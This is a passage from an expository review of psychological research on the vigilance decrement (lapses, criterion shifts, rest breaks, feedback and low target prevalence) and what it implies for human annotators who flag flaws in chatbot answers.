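Later work has cast doubt on the loss of discrimination. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had taken the ANTI-Vea. In part of that test, people report which way an arrow points, but press a different key if the arrow is slightly out of line. Evidence that had looked like a loss of discrimination now pointed to lapses instead.

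*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* was a harder test because its conditions were meant to encourage a loss of discrimination. Its 356 participants made 40 judgements a minute about whether two small dots, shown against moving visual noise, were further apart than a set distance. Parasuraman's classification would predict a fall in d′ for work this fast if participants had to remember the set distance. The data gave decisive evidence against a fall. Participants became stricter, lapsed more often and, during lapses, guessed "yes" less often. The same preprint reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of discrimination and attributed that result to a badly specified model. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), who include Yamani and McCarley, also found in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, that strictness and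 lapses account for most of the decrement.

Annotators seldom judge dots, so an experiment with numbers is more relevant here. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked online volunteers to imagine they were monitoring a computer network and to press the space bar when they suspected an attack. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds. The numbers came from a distribution centred on 490 on normal screens and on 510 on the 20% of screens that represented an attack. Individual numbers varied by about 20 in either direction, so a single number was weak evidence and the volunteers did best if they judged the average of all four.

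Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate among the 180 people analysed rose from 5% to 7%, and the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. Together, these changes roughly doubled the share of attacks missed through inattention alone, but only from about 1.5% to about 3%. Meanwhile, people became slightly better at judging the average, which nearly offset the extra misses. The hit rate fell by about one percentage point, too little to count as a decrement.

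Unlike observers in most sensory tasks, the volunteers did not become stricter. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because the instructions named 500 as the dividing line, so people could hold an exact cut-off in memory. This idea could be useful to people who write annotation guidelines, but the experiment did not include a group without the number. The small decline also may not generalise to other tasks. The same paper cites another digit task, with signals on 2% of trials or fewer, in which hits dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

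In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) propose another way to avoid the floor in false alarms. The paper presents no data, but recommends a task in which images follow one another without a gap and observers look for the few that stay on the screen slightly longer. Detection falls within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decrement several times in one sitting. Changing the instructions, rewards or share of longer-lasting images could make observers more willing to respond, raising false alarms to a measurable level.

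Two conference studies from the same laboratory show that the response format affects the vigilance decrement. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, observers pressed a key only for long images, and over time d′ fell and the criterion rose. Skinner and colleagues later required a "short" or "long" answer to every image. The criterion still rose, by about 0.07 per block of roughly five minutes, but d′ did not change detectably.

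The difference makes sense because, when observers respond only to signals, a missing response can mean either that they judged the stimulus to be short or that they weren't looking. Requiring an answer every time separates the two, since a failure to answer is recorded as an omission. Omissions became more frequent in the later experiment, but they did not account for the stricter criterion. The comparison is confounded, however, because images in the later experiment also stayed on the screen about twice as long, which made the task slower.

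Of the three causes, stricter judgement has had the most consistent support since Broadbent's time. The curve studies also provide good evidence for lapses, though much of that work comes from McCarley, Yamani and their co-authors, and the main independent check is the reanalysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues. A true loss of discrimination remains possible in some tasks. Jane Mackworth's forced-choice result is hard to attribute to stricter judgement, but lapses could explain it, since a person who isn't looking can only guess.

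### What each cause would look like in annotation logs

The participants were all laboratory observers or online volunteers, so the consequences for annotation are predictions. Testing some of these predictions takes very little extra data. Suppose again that 2% of answers are flawed and that a second person checks every flag. Suppose also that the project plants pairs in which exactly one answer contains a flaw of ordinary difficulty. An annotator who doesn't read a pair picks at random.

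| | Flags per 1,000 answers | Share of flags that are right | Right choice on planted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 114 | 14% | 93% |
| Stricter judgement | 63 | 22% | 93% |
| Weaker discrimination | 112 | 12% | 89% |
| 15% of items unread | 97 | 14% | 87% |

Stricter judgement is the easiest of the three to spot. The number of flags drops by almost half, and a larger share of them are right. A manager who looks only at how often flags are right would think the annotator had improved. Checking with planted flaws would show that the annotator now lets borderline errors through but still catches the obvious ones.

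The remedy for stricter judgement is to change what annotators consider worth flagging. A project can stop penalising unnecessary flags, replace the yes-or-no decision with a confidence scale, or write an explicit threshold into the guidelines, such as "flag any date that differs from the source". Stricter judgement affects comparisons between two answers less, because annotators have to choose one even when they are reluctant to flag problems.

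Weaker discrimination hardly changes the number of flags. It shows up as more missed subtle errors, no fewer false alarms, and lower accuracy on planted pairs. Encouraging the annotator to flag more or less would only exchange one kind of error for the other. The annotator needs an easier judgement, with the source next to the sentence, a shorter text, or more time per item.

An annotator who lapses produces fewer flags of every kind, but the remaining flags are as good as before, so the record looks like the same person's usual work with slightly fewer flags. A small set of blatant planted flaws can expose the lapses. With 20 of them, an annotator who skips 15% of items will miss two or more about five times in six, while one whose discrimination has weakened will do so about one time in fourteen. Very short reading times are another clue, though an annotator can also spend a long time looking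 at an answer while thinking of something else.

Asking an annotator who skips 15% of items to be more alert to errors would do harm. To bring the overall hit rate back to 80% while still skipping those items, the annotator would have to flag so readily that about a quarter of all sound answers would be wrongly flagged. It makes more sense to have someone else redo the items on either side of a missed blatant flaw, and to find out why the annotator stopped reading.

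## Why detection falls, and whether breaks and feedback restore it

Planted flaws can show a manager that an annotator has stopped reading some items, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A worn-out annotator needs a break, and a bored one may need a more varied queue. Better pay or regular scores might help an annotator who no longer thinks careful reading is worth the effort. Psychologists have proposed explanations of the vigilance decrement that match each of these cases, but they have not settled on one. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the decrement among the field's central questions, more than 75 years after Mackworth.

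### Four explanations

In 2008 Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for signals is hard, stressful work, and that doing it continuously uses up a limited capacity for processing information faster than the watcher can renew it. The theory fits people's reports of stress and fatigue after vigilance tasks, and the steeper fall in detection with weak signals and with successive tasks. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, add that blood flow in the brain declines along with detection. They concede that critics have long called the theory circular, since the main evidence that capacity has run out is the same fall in performance that the theory is meant to explain.

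One proposed physical basis for this capacity involves glucose, which fuels nerve cells. As Hemmerich and colleagues describe it, active neurons run short of glucose, and the brain can then draw on glycogen stored in neighbouring cells if the task seems worth it. This would explain why tired people can briefly recover when something important happens. There is still little evidence for the proposal, and studies that tested whether low blood sugar affects sustained attention found no effect.

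In the late 1990s, Tom Manly, Ian Robertson and their colleagues proposed almost the opposite, that vigilance tasks demand too little, so people withdraw their attention and respond mechanically. In their Sustained Attention to Response Task, people see digits one after another and press a key for every digit except 3. After a while, many press for 3 as well. Underload theories like this one fit the findings that people report more stray thoughts as a task goes on and that a second task can sometimes improve performance. They fit less well with the many experiments in which making the task harder makes detection fall more steeply.

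In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who later questioned whether discrimination falls at all, tried to reconcile the two views. They proposed that capacity stays constant, but that the mind wanders by default and people need executive control, the ability to hold attention to a chosen goal, to keep their capacity on the task. As control weakens over time, more capacity goes to daydreams. This hurts performance on hard tasks but not on easy ones, which leave capacity to spare. The account is weakest in explaining why control fades. Thomson and colleagues suggest that watchers settle into less effortful habits once they learn that signals are rare. Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract. They cite one study in which executive control did not decline with time on task and another in which its decline was only weakly related to the decline in detection.

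Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an opportunity-cost model in 2013 as a general theory of mental effort, not specifically for vigilance. According to the model, the mind keeps comparing the benefit of continuing a task with the value of whatever else it could be doing, usually without the person noticing. Effort feels unpleasant when the alternatives look better, and attention then moves towards them. Studies in which payment for good performance improves vigilance support the model. But nobody can observe how much a person values daydreaming, so a defender of the model can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the reward was too small.

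### What each explanation predicts

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, distinguish the depletion theory from accounts in which people redistribute a constant capacity. If capacity runs down, feedback or pay may persuade people to use more of it and so raise detection throughout, but detection should still fall at the same rate, because trying harder does not restore capacity. If people only redistribute their capacity, feedback or pay could also slow the decline. The table extends this reasoning to the other remedies. Some entries are inferences, because the proponents of each theory have not discussed every remedy.

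| | Rest | Change of task | Harder task | Higher pay | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Restores detection | Helps only if the new task uses other capacities | Steeper fall | Higher level, same fall | Higher level, same fall |
| Underload | Helps if it relieves the monotony | Helps | Smaller fall if the task is more absorbing | Smaller fall if it keeps people interested | Smaller fall |
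| Weakening control | Helps if control recovers | Helps if control recovers | Steeper fall | Smaller fall | Smaller fall |
| Opportunity cost | Helps if people do what they had been missing | Helps if the new task is more rewarding | Steeper fall unless the benefit grows too | Smaller fall | Smaller fall if results matter to people |

Rest is a poor way to test the theories, because all of them can explain why it would help. Feedback and pay better distinguish the depletion theory from the others.

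### The failure to replicate ego depletion

People who distrust the idea of "depletion" in psychology are usually thinking of ego depletion, a theory from social psychology that all acts of self-control draw on one general store of willpower. In a typical experiment, some people do a task that requires restraint while others do an easier version, and then everyone takes an unrelated test. Early studies found that the first group did worse. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined new data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, using data from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants.

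These are strong grounds for doubting that a short spell of effort weakens people for whatever they do next. They do not cast doubt on the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection within a single task that laboratories reproduce easily, or refute the theory of Warm and his co-authors. Helton and Russell complain that critics have merged that theory with ego depletion. They insist that vigilance depletes specific executive capacities, closely related to working memory, and has nothing to do with willpower in general. The two are also tested differently. According to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review of research on rest breaks, experimenters often try to induce ego depletion with fast concentration tests that demand constant responses, whereas a vigilance task consists mostly of waiting.

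Because of the failures to replicate ego depletion, resource theorists can no longer cite it as independent evidence that mental effort uses up a supply of anything. They have to rely on experiments in which people return to the same task after a rest.

### Two short interruptions, and attempts to repeat the result

Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, suspected that a goal fades from the mind if it stays active too long, just as people stop noticing a sensation that never changes. If so, a rest might be unnecessary, because briefly dropping the goal and picking it up again should keep it fresh. Ariga and Lleras gave participants some digits to remember during a visual vigilance task. Detection declined steeply among those who recalled the digits only at the end, but not among those who also had to recall digits now and then during the task.

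*Give Me a Break* (University of Illinois, 2011) tested 84 participants in four groups for about an hour. Performance held steady only in the group given two brief interruptions. With about 21 people per group, the study was too small to establish that there was no decline, but the idea attracted attention because it suggested that annotators could prevent one by doing something else for a few seconds.

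Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people to see whether performance would hold up better with brief switches to another task, or with content-free cues meant to jolt people out of a mindless state. Discrimination fell and responses slowed equally in these groups and the comparison groups. All groups reported the same workload and equally many stray thoughts, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, compared goal switches with rest while people judged the lengths of lines. Switching goals had no effect. The first rest break reversed the decline in discrimination, but a second one did not.

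Neither of these exactly repeated the original, and both came from a laboratory that favours the depletion theory. Still, 498 participants are a much better basis for a conclusion than 84. An annotation project should not expect a few seconds of distraction to protect detection.

### Longer breaks compared with a different task

Helton and Russell's 2015 experiments used interruptions of just under two minutes. People watched small black ovals flash on either side of a central cross 50 times a minute, and pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 mm from the cross instead of the usual 20 mm. In the first experiment, 266 students did this for about two minutes. For the next 1.76 minutes, some rested while a screen showed the time remaining, some looked for the letter O among forwards and backwards Ds, and the others continued the oval task. Everyone then did the oval task for another 53 seconds.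 Discrimination, measured by A′, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after the rest and fell by about 0.025 in the other two groups.

A second experiment, with 521 students, doubled the block length and added two memory tasks. In one, students saw four letters and then decided whether a further letter had been among them. The other was the same but used the positions of dots instead of letters.

| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change |
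|---|---|---|---|
| Rest with a countdown | 0.860 | 0.913 | +0.053 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | +0.024 |
| Looking for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | +0.004 |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | −0.011 |
| Continuing with the ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | −0.043 |

Only the gain after rest and the loss after continuing were statistically significant. Helton and Russell put more weight on the order of the five groups. They had predicted that rest would help most, followed by the letter memory task, because it involves neither spatial memory nor watching for a signal. The dot and letter-search tasks would come next, in either order, and continuing would come last. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, so the probability of a match by chance is 1.7%.

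That figure overstates the support for the theory. Nearly any explanation would put rest first and continuing last, which leaves only six possible orders, two of which fit the theory. The part of the result that specifically supports depletion therefore had a one-in-three chance of arising by luck. Helton and Russell have a better argument against underload, which is that resting in front of a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory task with new letters every time. The opportunity-cost model can explain why rest still helps, since people can think about whatever they like during it.

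The use of A′ is another weakness. In the earlier example, stricter judgement alone lowered A′ by 0.016. The gain after rest in the first experiment was also 0.016, so the students may only have become more willing to respond. The gain of 0.053 in the second is harder to explain this way. The experiments also establish the benefit of rest for only the next 53 seconds in one case and 1.76 minutes in the other.

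In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) followed only 45 students, but for longer. The students did Manly and Robertson's digit task for about half an hour. Halfway through, 15 of them watched a three-minute film of landscapes and 17 did a Stroop task, in which the meaning of a colour word interferes with naming its ink. The other 13 kept going, and only their accuracy dropped significantly. The advantage over them was clear enough for the Stroop group (p = 0.04) and doubtful for the film group (p = 0.10), but the two estimates were almost the same size, and the groups were too small to show which interruption is better. The effect covered the whole second half, a little over ten minutes.

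Chen and colleagues also stopped the students 34 times to ask whether their minds were on the task. Reported mind-wandering rose throughout, and equally in all three groups, so the interruptions preserved accuracy without making students feel more attentive. This fits poorly with the underload theory, which predicts that a break should restore both, and with any theory that attributes the decline entirely to mind-wandering. For the digits shown just before each question, the interruptions helped accuracy only when students said they were on task.

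A model of the students' speed and accuracy suggested that after the film, people kept up the rate at which they gathered evidence for holding back a response, while after the Stroop task this rate fell but people waited for more evidence before they answered. In signal-detection terms, the film came closer to preserving discrimination, while the Stroop task made people more cautious. However, Robison and colleagues point out that errors on this kind of task partly reflect haste, and that earlier attempts to improve speed or accuracy with feedback changed only one of the two.

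In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, performance improved again after breaks of only one minute between blocks. These breaks are much shorter than Mackworth's half-hour rests, but the tasks are also much faster, with about 50 events a minute, and detection falls within minutes. In *BanglaMemeX*, annotators had longer breaks, about once an hour. These experiments don't show whether splitting the same amount of rest into shorter breaks would help those annotators more. The second break in the study by Ross and colleagues didn't help, which is a reason not to assume that the benefits of breaks simply add up.

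In the oval experiments, Helton and Russell told people how long the rest would last because some earlier breaks had failed to help. The researchers suspected that people who do not know when a task will resume have to keep watching for it, which turns the break into another vigilance task. An annotator who refreshes a dashboard until new items appear is in the same position. If Helton and Russell are right, a project could make these gaps more restful simply by announcing when the next batch will arrive.

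In a conference abstract on task switching and mental fatigue, Klevak (2025) reports that switching tasks improved performance after people had been doing badly and impaired it after they had been doing well. This would be a reason to move annotators when their accuracy on planted items starts to fall, rather than on a fixed timetable. The finding needs confirmation before anyone redesigns a queue around it.

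### Harder tasks and better pay

If boredom caused the decrement, a more demanding task should reduce it. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* tested this with two versions of the digit task. In the demanding version, people correctly held back on 59% of 3s in the first block and 50% in the fourth. In the easier version, the rate stayed at about 65%. The depletion theory and the weakening-control account predict this pattern, but underload does not.

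Other results conflict with these, partly because "harder" can mean different things. Hemmerich and colleagues report steeper declines when signals are difficult to see, but better performance when the signals vary more in appearance or the task includes additional steps. Greater variety makes a task more demanding, but it also gives people something to attend to. In one experiment, light and heavy mental loads both produced a marked decrement and an intermediate load produced none. That result would reconcile the theories, but it has not always replicated.

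Many studies have found that people do better on vigilance tasks when they earn money or other rewards for good performance. Robison and colleagues count this as evidence that capacity is allocated rather than used up. The benefit may be short-lived, since Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewards during the watch improved performance only briefly. These studies rewarded performance, whereas a higher piece rate would mostly reward speed, so their results give no reason to expect that it would make annotators read more carefully. A bonus for each planted flaw caught, minus a deduction for each sound item flagged, would be closer to what the experimenters did.

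### Periodic feedback

About a dozen later studies found, as Mackworth did, that feedback reduces the decrement, but at least four found no benefit. Robison and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether feedback changes the rate of decline or only the overall level of performance.

The vigilance task was short and intense. A grey character appeared against a patterned background for 40 milliseconds, about 58 times a minute, and students pressed the space bar if it was a 0 and did nothing if it was a D or a backwards D. Each block had 90 characters, 15 of them zeros, followed by a ten-second pause. During the pause, the feedback group saw their hit rate minus their false alarm rate as a percentage, and the control group saw only a countdown. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest cannot account for a difference between them.

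In the first experiment, 595 students did five blocks in nine minutes, and 302 of them received feedback. d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of this difference arose after the first score appeared, when the feedback group improved and the control group got worse. From the second block to the fifth, both groups declined, by 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and 0.50 without. The feedback group had also received scores and a comparison with other people on earlier tests that day, which might have made them more competitive.

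The second experiment removed that complication and doubled the task to ten blocks, or 18 minutes. It compared 49 students who received feedback with 50 who did not. From the first block to the last, d′ fell with an effect size of d = −0.40 with feedback and d = −1.09 without. Each effect size is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, not an amount of d′. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 66% of the students with feedback got worse, against 86% without. The fitted slopes correspond to a loss of about 0.5 in d′ over the ten blocks with feedback and 1.1 without. Feedback also reduced the drift towards a stricter criterion.

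Feedback flattened the decline, which should not happen if the simple depletion theory is right. Robison and colleagues consider how a depletion theorist might explain this. Performance might suffer only when the capacity devoted to the task drops below some level, and feedback might keep people above that level while their total supply of it shrinks. In that case the benefit should disappear in a longer or harder watch, and 18 minutes may be too short to see that.

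The third experiment was meant to find out why feedback works. At the University of Notre Dame, 281 students did the same 18-minute task. One group had feedback throughout, another had it only for the first five blocks, and a third had none. If feedback teaches people to judge their own performance, its benefit should last after it stops; if it is a reward, the benefit should stop when the feedback does. Feedback had no benefit in this experiment. Detection declined at about the same rate in all three groups, and motivation dropped equally. One of the exclusion rules also removed 26 people from the group that had feedback only for the first five blocks, but only two from each of the others, which makes that group hard to compare with them.

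The Notre Dame students had done better on the vigilance task from the start, and they also scored more than a standard deviation higher on three reasoning tests. When Robison and colleagues included these scores in the analysis, they found that feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They suggest that people who score well already keep track of their own performance, so seeing a percentage on the screen adds little. This is plausible, but they had not planned the analysis, and the experiments differed in location as well as participants. The results show only that periodic feedback worked in two experiments with 694 students and failed in one with 281.

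Robison and colleagues review older studies in which people who trained with feedback tended to do better on later tests without it. Soldiers who had learned to spot improvised explosives this way also outperformed others afterwards. In both cases, though, detection still fell as the later test went on. False feedback sometimes helped as much as true feedback, and so did asking people to rate their own performance, which suggests that feedback works partly by making people pay attention to what they are doing. An annotation project could do that without planted items by asking annotators at the end of each batch how many flaws they think they missed.

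Scoring annotators requires planted items. The formula used in the experiments has an advantage over plain accuracy, since it gives reviewer A from the earlier examples a score of 70 and the stricter reviewer B only 51, although B had the higher accuracy. A score based on hits alone would be worse, because an annotator could raise it by flagging everything. Small batches make any score noisy. With ten planted flaws in a batch, a single miss lowers the score by ten points, and annotators may learn to ignore a number that varies this much.

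### Breaks and diversions in crowd work

Jeffrey Rzeszotarski, Peng Dai and colleagues applied the idea of short breaks to crowd work, in which people do long series of small paid tasks online. In 2013 they proposed that brief diversions, such as a game or a video, could relieve the monotony. In 2015 they reported that workers who were given short entertainments between tasks kept working longer than others and maintained the quality of their work.

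This is closer to annotation than flashing ovals are, and it is encouraging for employers because recruiting and training new workers is expensive. It is weaker evidence about detection. Workers who stay longer spend more time on task, so unchanged quality could mean either that the diversions prevented a decline or that quality doesn't decline in this kind of work. Workers also choose when to leave. If those who are tired of the task quit early when there are no diversions, the ones who remain will look good, and the comparison may miss a real benefit of the diversions.

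Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies of ways to maintain vigilance and sorted them into 18 strategies. He judged sleep and breaks, food or drink, meditation, and changes in the task context to be the most sustainable in real workplaces. This judgement does not rank the strategies by how many missed signals they prevent. To measure how much breaks improve annotators' detection, a project would have to assign breaks at random, plant the same number of flaws before and after each one, and count the flaws caught for long enough to see when the benefit wears off.

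## How rare flaws lower detection

Rest and feedback can help annotators whose attention has slipped, but even a rested, attentive annotator may miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rarer. In laboratory vigilance tasks, signals typically make up only 2% to 5% of events, and Grier (2003) notes that the share may be lower still in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. People looking for something this rare demand more evidence before they report it, and signal detection theory shows that they are partly right to do so.

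### The criterion that makes the fewest errors

Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, counting missed flaws and unnecessary flags equally. The reviewer should flag an answer if, given how wrong it seems (x), it is more likely to be flawed than sound.

Let x be 0 at the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that sound answers centre on −d′/2 and flawed ones on +d′/2. The height of a curve centred on m is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2). Dividing the height of the flawed curve by that of the sound one gives exp(d′x), which is how many times more often a flawed answer produces this impression than a sound one does. If p is the prevalence of flaws, the reviewer should flag the answer when

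p × exp(d′x) > 1 − p

The best cut-off is the point where the two sides are equal. Since x starts from the midpoint, this point is the criterion c:

c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Share of answers with a flaw | Best criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 500 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 160 |
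| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 62 |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 5 |

When 2% of 1,000 answers are flawed, the reviewer catches three or four of the 20 flaws and makes about 18 errors in all. Someone who passed every answer unread would make 20.

The table also shows what may happen when a developer improves a model. If the share of flawed answers falls from 20% to 2%, the number of missed flaws per 1,000 answers falls from 76 to 17, but the share missed rises from 38% to 83%. Flags fall from 160 to 5, so a project that judged the model by its flags would conclude that flaws had become about 32 times rarer, when they had become 10 times rarer.

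The best criterion is even stricter when discrimination is poor. With 2% of answers flawed, a reviewer using that criterion should catch 58% of the flaws if their d′ is 3, but only about one in 3,000 if it is 1, because such weak evidence rarely outweighs the rarity of flaws.

In practice a missed flaw is often worse than an unnecessary flag, which a second reader can dismiss in a minute. The formula allows for this if the odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two costs:

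c = ln([(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss])/d′

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 should catch 58% of flaws at 2% prevalence. That reviewer would flag 47 of every 1,000 answers, about 12 of them correctly. If a miss is 49 times as bad, this exactly offsets the rarity of flaws, and the best criterion is 0. Penalizing unnecessary flags lowers the best hit rate, which is only 10% if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also reduce the effect of low prevalence on real searchers.

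This describes an ideal reviewer who knows how common flaws are, but real annotators have to guess, and they may keep revising their guess as they work.

### Learning the rate during a session

In the classic experiment on signal rates, *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969), observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds for 40 minutes and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Signals appeared in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of rows, with a separate group of observers for each rate. Groups with more frequent signals detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that the signal rate affects the criterion and not d′.

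The criterion also became stricter during the 40 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* reports that this shift was larger when signals were rarer, while d′ did not change over time. This would be expected if observers began with similar expectations about how often signals would appear and the 2% group had to adjust theirs the most. Observers in the 2% group saw only about 24 signals in the whole session, so each person's hit rate is a rough estimate.

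In 1978 the psychologist A. Craig argued that much of the vigilance decrement might be an adjustment of this kind. On his account, observers try to report signals about as often as signals occur, a strategy known as probability matching. They usually report too many at first, because they expect more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, and hits fall along with false alarms.

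A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who expects 20% of answers to contain a flaw, and sets a cut-off to flag that share, catches 71% of flaws. If only 2% of answers are flawed, the same cut-off produces about 86 flags per 1,000 answers, over four times the number of flaws. When the reviewer cuts back to 20 flags per 1,000 to match the number of flaws, the hit rate falls to 40%. This 31-point drop is larger than the one Mackworth's observers showed over two hours, although the reviewer is neither tired nor less able to tell flawed answers from sound ones. At this flaw rate, the reviewer still catches more than twice as many flaws as one who sets the cut-off to minimise errors.

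Colquhoun and Baddeley tested the role of expectation by varying how often signals appeared in practice. People who practised with frequent signals showed a larger decrement in the main task than people who practised with rare ones. An annotation project recreates the frequent-signal condition when it trains people on a batch full of errors, then gives them a queue with almost none. Its flag rate would drop in the first hours even if annotators stayed just as attentive.

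Learning that signals are rare cannot explain the whole decrement. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after half an hour's rest, and a rest should not make people forget that. The experiments that fitted psychometric curves also found lapses, which the matching account does not predict. Telling annotators the expected rate of flaws at the start could separate learning from other causes. If the early fall in flags then disappears, it came from learning.

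### Rare targets in visual search

Visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects in a picture, is closer to annotation than most vigilance tasks are, because the picture stays visible until the searcher decides. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern now called the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment, volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon dropped from 50% to 2%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which a drop from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. People can miss 30% to 40% of targets when they appear in only 1% to 2% of displays, according to *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar,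 Rich and Wolfe, 2010).

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared in 40% to 60% of displays with searches where they appeared in 1% to 30%. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was 0.13 standard deviations and not significant. The shift in criterion grew roughly in proportion to the gap in prevalence, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

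The average shift may be too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data to include. But the direction is hardly in doubt, since the range in which Caruso and colleagues expect future results to fall is entirely on the stricter side.

People still seem to shift their criterion less than would be optimal under the formula. Someone who misses 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, with a neutral criterion, has a d′ of about 2.6. To make the fewest errors at 2% prevalence, this person should miss about 60%, well above the 30% to 40% that experimenters have found. The comparison is rough because it combines different experiments, but it suggests that real annotators would have a higher hit rate than the ideal reviewer's 17%.

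A searcher makes many decisions about one picture, so a single cut-off does not fully describe search. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposed what became known as the multiple-decision model. In this model, the searcher inspects one object after another and decides each time whether it is the target. If none seems to be, the searcher eventually gives up and reports that there is no target. When targets become rare, the searcher demands more evidence before accepting any object as the target and gives up sooner. In the experiment, the criterion and the time people took to report "no target" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time they took to find a target did not.

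When the model is applied to text, each sentence of a chatbot's answer corresponds to one of the objects. An annotator can miss a false sentence by reading and accepting it, or by deciding that the answer is fine before reaching it. Annotators who require stronger evidence before marking a flaw miss subtle flaws anywhere in the answer, while those who stop early miss flaws near the end, including blatant ones. A project could check for early stopping by comparing hit rates for planted flaws in the first and last paragraphs.

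In this model, long answers also encourage annotators to be stricter about what they flag. If an annotator wrongly suspects 1% of sound sentences, the chance of flagging a sound 12-sentence answer is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. To keep the false alarm rate for whole answers the same, the annotator has to require stronger evidence to flag each sentence as answers get longer.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, suggest that people may also search less and become more reluctant to report a target as a session continues. If so, rare flaws and long sessions would affect annotators in the same way, and a fall in hits would not show which was responsible.

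Researchers have found it hard to make people search more thoroughly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts and lists several failures. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help. Neither splitting the display in half nor filming the searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect, although filming improved detection overall. Delaying the response did not eliminate the effect. Letting people correct their last response helped in a simple task, where some misses are slips of the finger, but not in a harder baggage search.

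Changing the question worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, asking whether the chosen object was a target. An annotation project could use the first question by asking annotators for the most doubtful sentence in every answer and having someone else check only those sentences. This would take one check per answer even when almost all answers are sound, so it suits work in which a missed flaw has serious consequences.

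### Feedback and the opposite effect

In some experiments, people became more willing to report a target as it became rarer. David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call ambiguous dots blue. People's judgments shifted similarly when they decided whether faces were threatening or whether research proposals were unethical. Judging proposals resembles annotation more than searching for guns or letters does.

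Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They analysed data from 51 online volunteers who judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped unannounced from 50% to 10% after the first 200. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it, while d′ hardly changed in either condition. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same result if people did the part without feedback first. If they had just had feedback at 10% prevalence, they kept their strict criterion and the opposite effect did not appear.

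Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things with and without feedback. When targets become rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and feedback makes these obvious, so people become stricter about saying "yes". Without feedback, they notice only that they keep saying "no", so they may suspect that they have become too strict and start to say "yes" more readily.

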